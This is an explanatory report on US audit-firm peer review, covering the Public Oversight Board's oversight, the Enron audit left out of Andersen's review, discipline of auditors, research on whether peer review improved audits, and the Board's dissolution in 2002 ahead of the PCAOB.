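If only one audit in a thousand is defective, the chance that a random sample of 240 includes a defective one falls to 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 0.21. Reviewers deliberately choose riskier audits, so they should do better than this, though they will not recognise every bad audit. A sample of this size will usually reveal a firm that is careless throughout, but it will often miss a single disastrous audit at a mostly careful firm, and one such audit can ruin many investors.

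The lawsuits took the Enron audit out of peer review, which read working papers, and brought it before the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, which seldom read them. The committee appointed a task force, one of whose members had sat in on Andersen's December meeting, and forwarded to Andersen the Board's letter asking for an inquiry. Its staff analysed the allegations in the many complaints. The Board's final report added only that a meeting with Andersen was planned. If the committee had followed its usual practice at that meeting, it would not have questioned the people who had audited Enron and might not have asked for their working papers.

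### Would more authority have changed the result?

Line authority over Andersen or Deloitte would probably have made little difference by itself. The Board's staff saw Deloitte's working papers and findings, had time to question them and agreed with the conclusion, so they would have had no reason to order changes. The review method was also up to date. Andersen's reviewers were among those who tried out the tougher guidance that followed the Panel's work, which asked them to judge auditors' decisions as well as their paperwork.

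A different scope rule would have mattered more. Without the exclusion, Deloitte's reviewers and the Board's staff could together have read how Andersen's auditors justified Enron's accounting. The papers should at least have shown how the auditors reasoned about the transactions they knew of.

The exclusion had a serious purpose, however. The GAO pointed out that the self-regulatory system had no power to keep its investigative files confidential. If a reviewer had written down that the Enron audit was deficient, the shareholders suing Andersen could have tried to obtain the note for use in court. A firm facing such claims would have fought to keep reviewers out, on sound legal advice. The Panel thought that only legislation could keep the files confidential. Even if the AICPA had given the Board power over all its committees, Andersen would still have had the same reason to keep the file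 closed.

Reviewers could accept an exclusion only if it did not materially affect their coverage of the firm. Since Deloitte issued a clean report, it must have decided that leaving out Enron passed this test. Enron was only one audit in a sample of 240, but it mattered a great deal to what the public wanted to know about Andersen that December. Without any new legislation, the Peer Review Committee could have required reviewers to modify their report whenever a firm withheld the audit of one of its largest clients. This would have revealed nothing about the audit to the people suing Andersen, and it would have kept Andersen from advertising a clean result.

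The other weakness was timing, which changing the rule on lawsuits would not have fixed. Enron had already announced its restatement by the time the exclusion applied, so a damning review would have come too late to warn investors. An earlier warning could only have come from the 1998 review or from the original sample, before there was a lawsuit. Each review covered one year in three, so at least two of the four annual audits behind the restated accounts fell outside any review period. The Board believed the largest firms were big and complex enough to need a review every year, and in January 2002 the Practice Section approved limited annual procedures for the years between full reviews.

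In March 2002 the Board asked Congress to replace peer review at the big firms with annual inspections by the staff of a new independent institute, who could examine any of a firm's activities. The Board also wanted the institute to be able to subpoena documents and testimony, and to have legal protection for the confidentiality of what it learned.

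## What happened to firms that fell short?

Most firms that fell short stayed in the Practice Section but had to fix their quality controls and have the fixes checked. The Practice Section could expel a firm, but the two expelled firms identified by name were small practices that had not done what the Peer Review Committee asked. The Board imposed none of these consequences. Its staff attended the meetings and argued their views but did not vote.

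### From a letter to expulsion

| Consequence | Who decided | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of comments | The reviewing firm, if the Peer Review Committee accepted it | The letter and the firm's reply |
| Modified or adverse report | The reviewing firm, if the Peer Review Committee accepted it | The report, the letter and the reply |
| Corrective action after a peer review | The Peer Review Committee | Conditions that the firm had accepted in writing |
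| Corrective action after a lawsuit | The Quality Control Inquiry Committee | Nothing |
| Investigation of an individual | The AICPA's Ethics Division, often at the inquiry committee's suggestion | Often nothing |
| Expulsion or another formal sanction | A hearing panel of the Executive Committee, then an appeal panel | The firm's name and the decision |

A letter of comments was hardly a punishment. The Public Oversight Board said in 1993 that about 80 per cent of clean reports came with one, so a client learned little from finding a letter in its auditor's public file. When reviewers found a substandard audit, they could make the firm do the missing work, or withdraw its opinion and advise the client to correct its accounts. This helped the investors who were relying on that particular audit.

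The Peer Review Committee stepped in when a firm's own plan for improvement looked inadequate or when the same faults recurred in successive reviews. It could refuse to accept a report until the firm promised specific changes in writing. If the faults were severe, the firm had to convince the leader of the review team or another outsider that it had made the changes. Every firm that faced such demands after the 2000–2001 reviews agreed to them.

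Formal sanctions were for firms that broke the membership rules, refused to co-operate with either committee, or did something so egregious that correction was not enough. The Executive Committee's panels could reprimand, fine, suspend or expel. According to the Board's 1993 report, they had used only expulsion, and had rarely needed it because firms co-operated voluntarily. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because a firm could also do poor work repeatedly without ever reaching a hearing, as long as it accepted a remedy each time.

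The Board exerted its influence earlier, while the committees were still deciding. It reported in 1993 that its staff's recommendations often changed the make-up of review teams, the wording of reports and letters, and the corrective measures firms had to take, but it gave no figures.

### What the totals add up to

The Public Oversight Board published running totals for both committees in its last annual report. The peer review figures cover 1978 to June 2001, and the inquiry figures cover November 1979 to March 2002.

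| Committee | Action | Year to June 2001 | Since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Oversight of the firm's internal monitoring | 38 | 476 |
| Peer review | Checks by reviewers or a committee member on the firm's progress | 17 | 251 |
| Peer review | Outside consultant to review accounts before release, or do similar work | 19 | 137 |
| Peer review | Training in specified subjects (counted only since July 1988) | 21 | 92 |
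| Peer review | Early repeat of the peer review | 1 | 55 |
| Peer review | Changes to the firm's quality control manuals | 7 | 51 |
| Inquiry | Firm took suitable corrective measures | 11 | 152 |
| Inquiry | Special review, wider peer review or inspection of other work | 8 | 85 |
| Inquiry | Ethics Division opened a case on senior audit staff | 19 | 96 |
| Inquiry | Request to consider changing professional standards or guidance | 1 | 54 |
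| Inquiry | Request for a warning to the profession | 2 | 28 |

Peer review actions totaled 1,062. In nearly half of them, someone watched the firm inspect itself, and only 55 required the firm to undergo another full review early. Inquiry actions totaled 415. Of these, 237 dealt with firms, 96 dealt with individuals, and 82 were requests to standard-setters and other technical groups that imposed nothing on the firm concerned.

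These totals are decent evidence that the committees did not approve firms without scrutiny. In the year to June 2001, the Peer Review Committee took 103 major corrective actions, compared with 368 reviews. The totals are poor evidence of anything else, because one firm or lawsuit could account for several actions, and the Board did not separate large firms from small ones or say whether the faults came back. The 152 corrective measures are especially hard to interpret, since some firms may have made the changes before the committee asked.

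The count of 96 ethics cases must leave out many people the Ethics Division investigated, because before 1998 the division opened an investigation in most of the cases that the inquiry committee closed. The committee's four-point rating, introduced in 1998, was meant to reduce the number of investigations. From July 2000 to March 2002 the committee recommended investigating 12 cases and asked the division to consider investigating 16 others, and the division opened investigations in 27 of the 28. The committee also referred 19 accountants who worked for the audited companies, mainly finance chiefs. The Board published no tally of how the cases ended.

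### The expulsion of Harold Y. Spector

The final annual report describes one expulsion. The firm of Harold Y. Spector, CPA, received an adverse report on its 1999 peer review. The Peer Review Committee accepted the report on the understanding that the firm would take remedial steps. The firm did not take them, and the committee recommended a sanction. On 17 December 2001 a hearing panel voted to expel the firm and to announce the expulsion in *The CPA Letter*, an AICPA newsletter. An appeal panel upheld the decision on 8 February 2002.

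The firm was therefore removed two to three years after a finding that its quality controls had failed. It finally lost its membership because it had not carried out the remedy. The next known case followed the same pattern. *Firm expelled from SEC Practice Section*, an AICPA notice, reports that on 28 June 2002, eight weeks after the Board closed, a panel expelled the firm of Roger G. Castro, CPA, of Oxnard, California. The firm had audited public companies without the second-partner review required of members, and had not co-operated with the Peer Review Committee.

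There were earlier expulsions too, since the Board referred to them in 1993, but it gave neither names nor numbers.

### What a firm lost by leaving

For the first decade or so, firms lost very little by being expelled. Membership was voluntary, and in 1980 about 600 firms that audited at least one public company had not joined. An expelled firm became another non-member, though the SEC had promised to make its own inquiry.

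The threat of expulsion became more serious when an AICPA bylaw required members who audited public companies to work for a Practice Section firm. The GAO dates this change to 1988, and the Public Oversight Board dated it to January 1990. The later date fits better with the peer reviews of 1991, which were the first for roughly 300 firms, most of which had joined because of the rule. After the change, accountants at an expelled firm had to give up their public-company clients, leave the firm or leave the AICPA.

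Accountants could leave the AICPA and still keep their state licences. The SEC had considered making peer review compulsory for nearly all auditors of public companies, but doubted it had the power. In 1993 the Board acknowledged that some sole practitioners and small firms were still auditing public companies without ever having had a peer review. It asked the SEC to make companies disclose whether their auditors had been reviewed, which would at least have warned investors.

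At a very large firm, the bylaw would have forced thousands of accountants to make that choice at once, and hundreds of companies might have needed a new auditor. A panel of practising auditors seems very unlikely to have voted for this, and the large firms presumably knew it. Expulsion was a credible threat mainly against firms whose departure would have affected few people.

### Did the Board name large firms?

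The Board seldom named firms in order to criticise them. Its final report did not name the two Big Five firms that had co-operated poorly with the inquiry committee. The closest it came to a public rebuke was its January 2002 letter about Andersen's audits of Enron, which asked for an inquiry but did not reach a verdict. By then, newspapers had been writing about Andersen for weeks.

In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers, another of the Big Five, had found more than 8,000 breaches, of varying seriousness, of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients. The firm had its regular peer review that year. Reviewers had to test independence, among other areas, and the Board's staff followed the work from the planning stage. The reviewers gave the firm a clean report with a letter of comments. The firm may have fixed its controls by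 the time they were tested, but the Board's account of the review does not mention the breaches.

The Board was more willing to criticise the AICPA and the Practice Section by name, the bodies it existed to watch. It may also have worried that firms would stop talking freely to the inquiry committee if candour led to bad publicity. A large firm that handled its lawsuits badly could expect a private complaint to its senior managers or general counsel. Both unnamed firms responded, one by changing its reporting procedures and the other by sending a partner to discuss the committee's concerns.

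### Why discipline was slow and mostly hidden

The Ethics Division usually waited two to three years for the courts or the SEC to finish before taking up a case against an auditor. It then took another 18 months on average, so a decision came roughly three and a half to four and a half years after the case began. By 2002 the Practice Section had paid for three more staff members, and the division hoped to finish its part in 11 to 14 months.

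The division told the GAO that it waited out of fairness to the accused member, since the people suing him might obtain its files. Air crash investigators have less of this difficulty because federal law generally keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident out of the resulting lawsuits. The division said that with similar protection it could have investigated during the lawsuit.

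Without the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, the division relied on the co-operation of the person it was investigating and could not talk to the plaintiff or the client company. Its staff thought subpoenas would make investigations more effective but not much quicker, so legal protection for the files was the more urgent need.

The delay looked worse because the division's proceedings were confidential, so outsiders often could not learn why it had punished someone, or whether it had. Its heaviest penalty was the loss of AICPA membership. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness wanted the Board to publish more about these cases each year, but as totals without names.

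The public could not count on other authorities to act sooner either. SEC investigations usually took two to three years or longer. State boards could revoke a licence, but the Panel found that some lacked the money and the means to investigate. Their national association complained that neither the AICPA nor the SEC shared information freely, although the SEC said its staff discussed cases with state investigators. The Ethics Division had agreements to share its findings with only four states, and it could do so only if the accused member consented.

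The Public Oversight Board slowly came to believe that discipline needed a law behind it. In 1993 it had opposed a new investigating body for auditors, even one with subpoena power and protected evidence. In 2002 Bowsher told the Senate that discipline was neither timely nor effective, and that sanctions "have not been meaningful". Yet the Board wrote in its final annual report that the inquiry process was "functioning as designed". Both judgements can be true, because the profession had designed the process to leave blame for others to decide.

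### The three options of 2001

Until 2001 a partner whose work the inquiry committee had questioned could go on signing audits while everybody waited for the courts. A new membership rule, which the Panel had proposed, dealt with this gap. It covered cases reported after 1 January 2001. The firm first had to review the disputed audit and the performance of the senior people on it. If the committee then referred the case to the Ethics Division and the division deferred it, the firm had to do one of three things with the partner:

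- dismiss or retire him
- take him off all public-company audits until the ethics case ended
- let him continue under additional oversight on every public-company audit.

Under the third option, the firm's chief executive chose a senior technical partner, who had to oversee the work for at least a year. After that, the chief executive decided how much oversight the public interest required. The firm made the choice, and peer reviewers and the Board could check that it had carried it out.

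The Board had recommended something similar in March 1993, when it urged firms facing such allegations to decide whether to "monitor, reassign or terminate" the senior people involved. The 2001 rule made action compulsory in the cases the committee referred, without waiting for a court or needing a new law.

The Board and the Practice Section told the GAO that the options were in effect "career ending". That description fits the first option and perhaps the second, but a partner under the third could keep his clients. The early results were mild. By March 2002 the committee had closed 23 cases under the new rule, three of which had led to a referral. One firm took its partner off public-company audits, another chose additional oversight, and the third firm had not decided, although the partners concerned were not leading audits at the time.

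The restrictions still applied to a partner who moved to another member firm, but they lapsed if he joined a firm outside the Practice Section. The bylaw should have kept him from auditing public companies there unless he gave up his AICPA membership.

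## Did overseen self-regulation make audits better?

Peer review helped people tell weak small audit firms from sound ones, and some of the weak firms lost clients because of the published reports. The evidence that it made audits better is weaker. For the largest firms, which audited most of the stock market by value, there is hardly any evidence either way.

Researchers have often failed to distinguish whether reviewers identify poor firms (detection), whether clients respond to the reports (publicity), and whether audits improve (quality). Reviewers can spot a poor firm even if nobody reads their report. Clients can leave a firm after a bad report while its remaining audits stay as poor as before. Audits can improve because firms prepare for the reviewers' visit, whatever the reviewers find.

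Most of the figures come from the AICPA's public file of peer review reports. Even a clean report usually listed weaknesses, so "spotless" here means a clean report that listed none.

### Did reviewers find the weak firms?

Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used 158 of one malpractice insurer's files on local and regional accounting firms to test whether peer review findings predicted claims of auditor negligence. The more weaknesses reviewers had listed, the more likely a firm was to face a claim, and some kinds of weakness predicted claims better than others. Firms with poor reviews also tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

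This is good evidence of detection because the test did not depend on another reviewer's opinion. But a claim is only an allegation, and a risky client may sue a competent auditor. The sample also left out the Big Five.

In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 firms, excluding Arthur Andersen, using each firm's latest review from 1997 to 2003. The 33 firms with clients that the SEC had pursued over materially misleading accounts were less likely to have a spotless report, and their reviewers had listed more weaknesses. However, the data could not rule out that the SEC had used the reviews to decide which audits to investigate.

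A further test became possible when government-backed inspectors from the PCAOB replaced peer reviewers for public-company audits. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, studied 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007. The inspectors reported more defects at firms that peer reviewers had criticised, even after adjusting for firm size. The two judgements were not fully independent, though, because the PCAOB seems to have used the old reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Of the previously reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 per cent had a modified or adverse report from peer reviewers, compared with 3 per cent in 2005 and none in the next two years. Inspectors may also have looked harder for defects at firms where they expected to find them.

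One result points the other way. Lennox and Pittman cite work by Gunny and Zhang on the quality of the profits that audited companies reported. On this measure, PCAOB reports that cited breaches of accounting rules separated better auditors from worse ones, but peer review reports did not.

Overall, reviewers could rank small firms with some accuracy but were much less willing to fail them. Only 41 of the 1,001 reports (4 per cent) were modified or adverse, and more than half of the other 960 listed at least one weakness. Nobody knows how many firms deserved to fail, so the low rate cannot prove that reviewers were lenient, but what is known about the choice of reviewer makes it look suspicious.

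Lennox and Pittman examined 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. After a modified or adverse report, 18 of 26 firms (69 per cent) changed their reviewer, compared with 283 of 881 (32 per cent) after a better report. Some of the 18 may have had innocent reasons, but a reviewer who gave an unfavourable report stood a good chance of losing the work.

Results also depended on who did the review. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were tougher on rivals, though critics had expected them to be more lenient. Reviewers reported more problems when they had an office within 50 miles of the firm, or when both were national firms. A firm that wanted a gentle review could hire a reviewer from farther away. Teams picked by the AICPA were also harsher than teams from the accounting associations, but there were only 14 AICPA teams.

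*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews 47 studies of both systems, and they do not all agree on this. Wallace looked at 352 reviews from the early 1980s and saw no link between the type of reviewer and the number of findings. Anantharaman later compared the last peer review of 407 firms with their first PCAOB inspection. Firms that had chosen their own reviewers tended to look better in the peer review than in the inspection. Anantharaman's study has the advantage of checking peer reviews against an outside inspection.

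This problem continued after the Board closed. Peer review still covers audits that the PCAOB does not inspect, and about 23,500 firms took part in 2020, according to *Expanding the Scope of Peer Reviews*, a conference paper. In a study of New York firms that audit employee benefit plans, Reidenbach (2020) found that the reviewer's reputation and relative status predicted the number of deficiencies better than any other factor.

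In a survey by Russell and Armitage that Löhlein describes, almost half the firms admitted to working on the selected audit files before handing them to the reviewers. About a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewers saw.

Hilary and Lennox read the letters in which firms replied to their reviewers and found none that disputed the findings. They took this as a sign that the reported weaknesses were real. It could also mean that reviewers wrote down only what the firm had already accepted. By contrast, 86 firms openly disagreed with PCAOB inspectors, whom firms did not choose or pay.

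*No Eulogy upon the Demise of the Public Oversight Board* (Bravick, 2007) quotes the Wall Street Journal as writing in 2002 that no large accounting firm had ever received an unfavourable review. If the Big Five always passed, their review reports could not help anyone choose between them.

### Did bad reports cost firms clients?

Hilary and Lennox counted the public companies that each firm won and lost in the year after its report. They ignored cases in which the auditor had resigned, because a careful auditor may drop a risky client. Their main measure was

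(clients gained − clients lost) ÷ (1 + clients at the start)

The extra 1 avoids dividing by zero for firms with no public clients. A firm that lost its only public client scored −50 per cent, while a firm with 99 clients that lost one scored −1 per cent.

On average, firms with clean reports that listed no weaknesses gained 3.5 per cent. Firms with clean reports that listed weaknesses lost 0.3 per cent, and firms with modified or adverse reports lost 6.8 per cent. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for firm size, lawsuits and each firm's gains and losses in the previous year.

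The average loss of 6.8 per cent came from a small number of firms. Within a year, 12 of the 41 firms with bad reports had a net loss of public clients, 2 had a net gain and 27 saw no change. The publicity therefore had no visible effect on most of these firms' public-company business. The typical firm in the study had 25 staff and one public client, and about a third of firms had no public clients.

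The reports were not linked to client changes in the twelve months before publication, which suggests that clients learned something new from them rather than already knowing which auditors were poor. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as a missing list of the companies in which the firm's staff should not invest, but not to weaknesses they could have noticed. The timing is stronger evidence, because the researchers used their own judgement to sort the weaknesses into those two groups.

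Hilary and Lennox's findings are compatible with surveys that make them look surprising, because a few attentive clients are enough to produce an average change of a few per cent. Woodlock and Claypool surveyed 68 audit committees of large companies and found that only 28 per cent had looked at peer review reports before choosing an auditor. Schneider and Ramsay found that the reports did not sway 193 bank lending officers unless somebody showed them the results.

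Lennox and Pittman then repeated the exercise with 1,982 peer reviews, including the original 1,001, and set the results beside the PCAOB's reports.

| Report | Number of reports | Firms gaining clients on balance | Firms losing clients on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: spotless | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review: clean, with weaknesses | 900 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Peer review: modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |
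| PCAOB: no defects listed | 248 | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB: one defect | 148 | 20.3% | 12.2% |
| PCAOB: several defects | 149 | 32.2% | 34.2% |

The study found no statistically significant link between PCAOB reports and client changes. The bottom row is hard to interpret because inspectors examine more audits at bigger firms and so list more defects there, and bigger firms constantly gain and lose clients. The figures lean slightly in the expected direction, so it is safer to say that the study failed to detect an effect than that there was none.

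Oddly, clients paid more attention to reports by other auditors than to reports by an official inspector. Lennox and Pittman attribute this to what the PCAOB left out of its public reports. A peer review report gave the firm an overall verdict and listed faults in its quality controls. The public part of a PCAOB report gave no verdict and listed only the defects in individual audits. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. When Lennox and Pittman separated the two kinds of weakness in the peer reviews, they found that clients had reacted mainly to the overall verdict and the faults in quality controls, which the new system withheld.

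Clients also reacted less to peer reviews after the reviews stopped covering audits of public companies in 2004. On the study's logarithmic measure of client gains and losses, the drop after a modified or adverse report shrank from 0.25 to 0.05. Public companies had little reason to care how an auditor handled its private clients' audits.

Other researchers disagree about the effect of the PCAOB's reports. By Löhlein's account, Daugherty, Dickins and Tervo studied 748 inspections of smaller firms and found that firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose clients. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang found the same for small firms whose inspectors had cited breaches of accounting rules. Offermanns and Peek found that the share prices of audited companies moved about 29 per cent as much when the reports came out as they did on an earnings announcement. The disagreement is not only about which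 defects count, because Lennox and Pittman had checked separately for serious defects and still found no effect. PCAOB reports probably have some effect on small firms that is hard to measure.

The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fails to deal with them in time. Daugherty and colleagues found no evidence that these late disclosures led firms to lose clients, which suggests that publicity does not work simply by revealing hidden faults.

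Few firms let their quality control defects become public. Hermanson and Houston could find only 20 smaller firms whose defects the PCAOB had published in 2005 and 2006, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss. Clients also learned of defects late. The average PCAOB report in Lennox and Pittman's sample appeared eight and a half months after the inspectors finished, and the firm then had another year to fix the defects before the PCAOB published them. A client would have learned of them at least twenty months after the inspectors left. By contrast, the AICPA published a peer review, including any faults it found, as soon as its committee had accepted it.

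### Did audits improve?

Researchers had their best chance to find out in the 1980s, when peer review was voluntary and they could compare firms that had joined with firms that had not. Löhlein describes several such studies. Deis and Giroux used 308 state checks on audits of Texas school districts and found that reviewed firms did better work. Giroux, Deis and Bryan found that reviewed firms in Texas charged higher fees because they spent more hours on each audit, not because they charged more per hour. Krishnan and Schauer examined the accounts of 164 organisations, mostly clients of smaller firms, and found that those with reviewed auditors followed the disclosure rules more closely. Rollins and Bremser found that reviewed firms were less likely to face SEC sanctions.

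The main exception is a study of 935 California school district audits from 1986, in which O'Keefe, King and Gaver found no link between taking part in peer review and breaking the reporting standards.

These comparisons have a serious flaw because careful firms, which had less to fear from a review, may have been the first to volunteer. Hilary and Lennox found a sign of this among the later reviews. Firms that did not have to belong to the Practice Section, because they had no public clients, got better reports than firms that had to. If good firms were more likely to volunteer, the volunteers would outperform other firms even if peer review did not improve their work.

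Following the same firms over time avoids this problem. Bremser and Gramling found that reviewers made fewer comments on 66 firms at a later review than at an earlier one. Colbert and Murray found that small firms that had been reviewed more times got better ratings. Across the system, the average number of weaknesses in an unmodified report fell from 3.06 in the early 1980s to 1.04 in 1997–2003. Firms may have become better auditors, but they may also have become better at preparing their files. Firms also had a habit of changing reviewers after a bad report, which would lower the average without any change in the audits.

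Grant, Bricker and Shiptsova ran laboratory experiments in which 142 students played auditors. Average quality was hard to sustain when nobody checked the work, and it rose under peer review. This is useful evidence that peer review can work, though the students had no clients to please or partners to answer to.

Practising auditors were less impressed. Only 30 per cent of the 115 firms that responded to Felix and Prawitt said peer review had improved their audits. In a survey by Ehlen and Welker, more than a third of reviewed firms in the AICPA's division for audit firms called the process more "cosmetic" than "substantial". Auditors had some reason to complain about an expensive inspection, but also to defend a system that kept the government out.

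The chairman of the Panel on Audit Effectiveness told the Journal of Accountancy, in *Head of Audit Effectiveness Panel Speaks Out*, that the Panel had directly examined 126 audits by the eight largest firms over two years. The magazine's headline for the draft findings was *Panel Finds Audits Are Sound, But Need Improvement* (2000). The Panel wanted auditors to do some forensic-style work on every audit to improve their chances of catching fraud, which implies that many were not doing so after more than twenty years of peer review.

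This is the most relevant evidence on the large firms. It measures how good their audits were, but it can't show whether peer review had made them better, because all eight firms had been through the system and the Panel had no comparable sample from the years before the system began.

Research on the PCAOB has been more successful at linking inspections to later improvement. Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia studied 4,719 clients of the Big Four audit firms and found less evidence of managers manipulating profits after each of the first two rounds of inspections. DeFond and Lennox found that almost half of small auditors left the public-company market between 2002 and 2004, and that those who left had been doing poorer work. The average audit could therefore improve without any single firm improving. But the 2002 law also restricted consulting by auditors and made company executives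 certify their accounts, so researchers cannot attribute all of the improvement to inspections.

More than twenty years later, people still disagree about how to measure a good audit. In a 2026 article for the Cato Institute, a PCAOB board member complained that inspectors were finding more deficiencies even though companies were correcting their published accounts less often than a decade earlier. The board member blamed a preoccupation with paperwork and wanted Congress to abolish the PCAOB as a separate body. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) judged audits by their accuracy and concluded that quality was higher than people generally think. Regulators have called that standard simplistic. Companies may also correct their accounts less often because they keep better books, or because nobody has noticed the errors.

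### The comparison nobody could make

Once the AICPA had made peer review compulsory, only a few small, atypical auditors of public companies remained outside it. There was no similar group of large firms without peer review to compare against, and no parallel system of peer review without a Board. Even a perfect study of the reviews therefore could not separate the effects of the reviewers, the Practice Section's committees, the Board, the SEC and the fear of lawsuits.

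The Board gave no figures for its influence on individual reviews. That influence could have made the reviews more accurate, or it could have reassured the public about reviews that would have been much the same without the Board. The reforms that followed the Panel's work might have offered a test, but in May 2002, after the Board had closed, the GAO judged that it needed more experience with them before it could evaluate them.

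The Board could have produced better evidence itself. Its staff chose which reviews to visit by the firm's size and record, which was sensible for supervision but meant that the visited firms already differed from the others. If the staff had chosen some visits at random from among similar small firms, a researcher could later have compared the lawsuits, corrected accounts and PCAOB findings of visited and unvisited firms to estimate the effect of a visit. With only a few dozen visits a year, this would have taken many years. It would also have needed a complete archive, and the AICPA told Hilary and Lennox that it kept no copies of a firm's earlier reviews.

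## Why did the Board dissolve itself, and what replaced it?

On 20 January 2002 the Board voted unanimously to dissolve itself. Three days earlier Harvey Pitt, the SEC's new chairman, had announced a plan for overseeing auditors that gave the Board no role. By then the Board and the largest firms had been in dispute for two years, mainly over inspections that the Board wanted to run itself. That summer Congress created the PCAOB and gave it the legal powers the Board had lacked.

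### The reviews that the firms would not pay for

The Board usually oversaw inspections done by others, but on 9 December 1999 Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, asked it to carry out some of its own. He was concerned that audit firms had weak controls over compliance with independence rules, which, for example, bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. The Board agreed on 21 December. Two weeks later, news broke of more than 8,000 breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and critics asked whether a similar search would find as many at the other large firms. The Board began preparing special reviews of the eight largest firms.

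On 3 May 2000 David Brumbeloe, the director of the Practice Section, wrote to the Board's executive director that the Practice Section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the special reviews until it and the Board had decided that the reviews would take place and "all parties" had agreed to the work plan (Brumbeloe 2000). The Practice Section also put off Bowsher's request for one firm to volunteer to help revise the plan.

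Brumbeloe later told the magazine CFO that he had not meant to threaten the Board's funding, only to suspend the work until the SEC, the Board and the profession agreed on its scope. Customers often settle a job's scope before they pay, but these customers were the firms under inspection, and they could have postponed the reviews indefinitely by not agreeing. Even the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, reported that the Practice Section would "discontinue funding" until everyone had agreed.

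KPMG, Deloitte & Touche and Andersen also denied supporting any cut-off. They said they had funded the Board at the levels it requested since 1977, and that the five largest firms had already paid more than $2.5 million for the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, over $1 million more than the original budget. They argued that the Board should be as independent of the SEC as of the profession. That was a reasonable point, since the SEC had asked for the reviews and was also preparing stricter independence rules, which the firms opposed in part, and bad results would have strengthened the SEC's case.

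Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, made the letter public on 10 May. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Consider Rules to Curb Conflicts of Interest by Auditors* quotes him calling the decision "a significant setback to self-regulation and independent oversight". Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the Board's longest-serving member, called it the worst incident in his 17 years there. PwC then broke with the other firms. Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008) reports that its chief executive, James Schiro, said funding for the reviews "must be continued" and urged the other firms to pay their share. PwC had already suffered bad publicity, so it had little to lose from a search of its rivals' files.

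In June 2000 the Big Five and the SEC agreed that the Board should conduct more limited reviews, covering at least the nine months ending on 31 March 2000.

### A budget ceiling and a wait for documents

The dispute also affected the talks about the Board's charter. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness had called "no-strings-attached" funding essential, but the charter of February 2001 limited the Board to $5.2 million a year. The Board told the GAO that the idea of a cap had come from the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms. Turner recalled that the SEC was struggling to get the firms to accept any charter, and that Levitt, the Board's strongest ally in government, accepted a cap as a way to win their agreement.

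Bowsher opposed the ceiling and worked to soften it. The final text linked it to inflation and let the Board ask for more. It also barred the Practice Section and the AICPA from withholding money for any reason after reviewing the budget with the Board, which in principle ruled out another refusal like that of May 2000. The ceiling was more than 50 per cent above the Board's regular spending. But special studies had brought total spending in 2000 to within about $700,000 of the new ceiling, so two large inquiries in one year might have forced the Board to ask the profession's permission to exceed it.

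By then money was no longer the main obstacle. In the autumn of 2000 Turner formally asked the Board to do the narrower reviews in place of the original ones, and the Board started work in November. In July 2001 it asked the firms for documents and tried to negotiate a confidentiality agreement with them. In October it sent them a programme for judging whether their controls were well designed and in place, and in January 2002 it sent another for testing whether the controls worked. By mid-January, more than two years after Turner's first letter, the firms had neither signed an agreement nor delivered the documents, and the Board had not completed any reviews.

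The Board blamed "some of the firms" for the delay. The firms had a plausible reason to be careful, because the Board meant to publish its reports and a court could order it to give its papers to people suing the firms, even if it had signed a confidentiality agreement. That caution would explain slow negotiations better than it explains six months without the documents, some of which must have been routine.

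### Did the threat of publicity work?

The refusal of May 2000 shows that the threat of publicity, which the Board and the Panel had relied on, did not deter the Practice Section. Once the refusal was public, though, the profession backed down within weeks, and the Board's budget rose substantially the following year.

The retreat was partial, since the firms obtained narrower reviews and a ceiling. The Board probably could not have forced the retreat alone. Levitt released the letter in a speech that proposed new rules for auditors, so the firms had to worry about his next move as well as the press coverage. A press release from the Board might have attracted much less notice.

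Publicity did even less to get the documents. Brumbeloe's letter had a date, an author and a sentence that reporters could quote, but a late document gives them little to report, and each side can blame the other's lawyers for the delay. Levitt had also left the SEC in early 2001. The Board's bargaining position had depended heavily on who ran the SEC, and its charter gave it no control over that.

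### How the Board learned of Pitt's plan

The Board recounted the events in its last annual report. On 4 December 2001, two days after Enron's bankruptcy, it held a dinner in honour of its first chairman, John McCloy. Barry Melancon, the AICPA's president, told Bowsher there that the profession and the SEC were working on changes to how auditors were governed. Bowsher asked that the Board be included, and Melancon assured him that it would be. Pitt had invited the chief executives of the Big Five to a series of private meetings, one of which took place that same day.

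On 4 January, leaders of the Practice Section repeated the promise. Six days later, Pitt left Bowsher a voice message. Bowsher called back twice, but they did not speak before Pitt's press conference on 17 January. A few hours before it began, Melancon called to say that the Board would be redundant and had no place in the new structure.

*Regulation of the Accounting Profession* (Pitt, 2002) described a new body, made up mostly of members of the public, that would discipline auditors and monitor the quality of their work. It would have a permanent staff with no ties to any audit firm, and firms would stop reviewing one another. The SEC would continue to handle cases in which auditors might have broken the law and leave lapses of ethics or competence to the new body.

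Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt on 21 January that the members felt they had no recourse but to close the Board. They thought it had become a lame duck, and that staying on would mislead the public by giving the appearance of oversight and would look like approval of the plan. The Board compared its decision to an auditor's resignation after a fundamental disagreement with a client. The charter, the refusal of funds and the stalled reviews had all contributed, but the Board called its exclusion from the talks the "precipitating factor".

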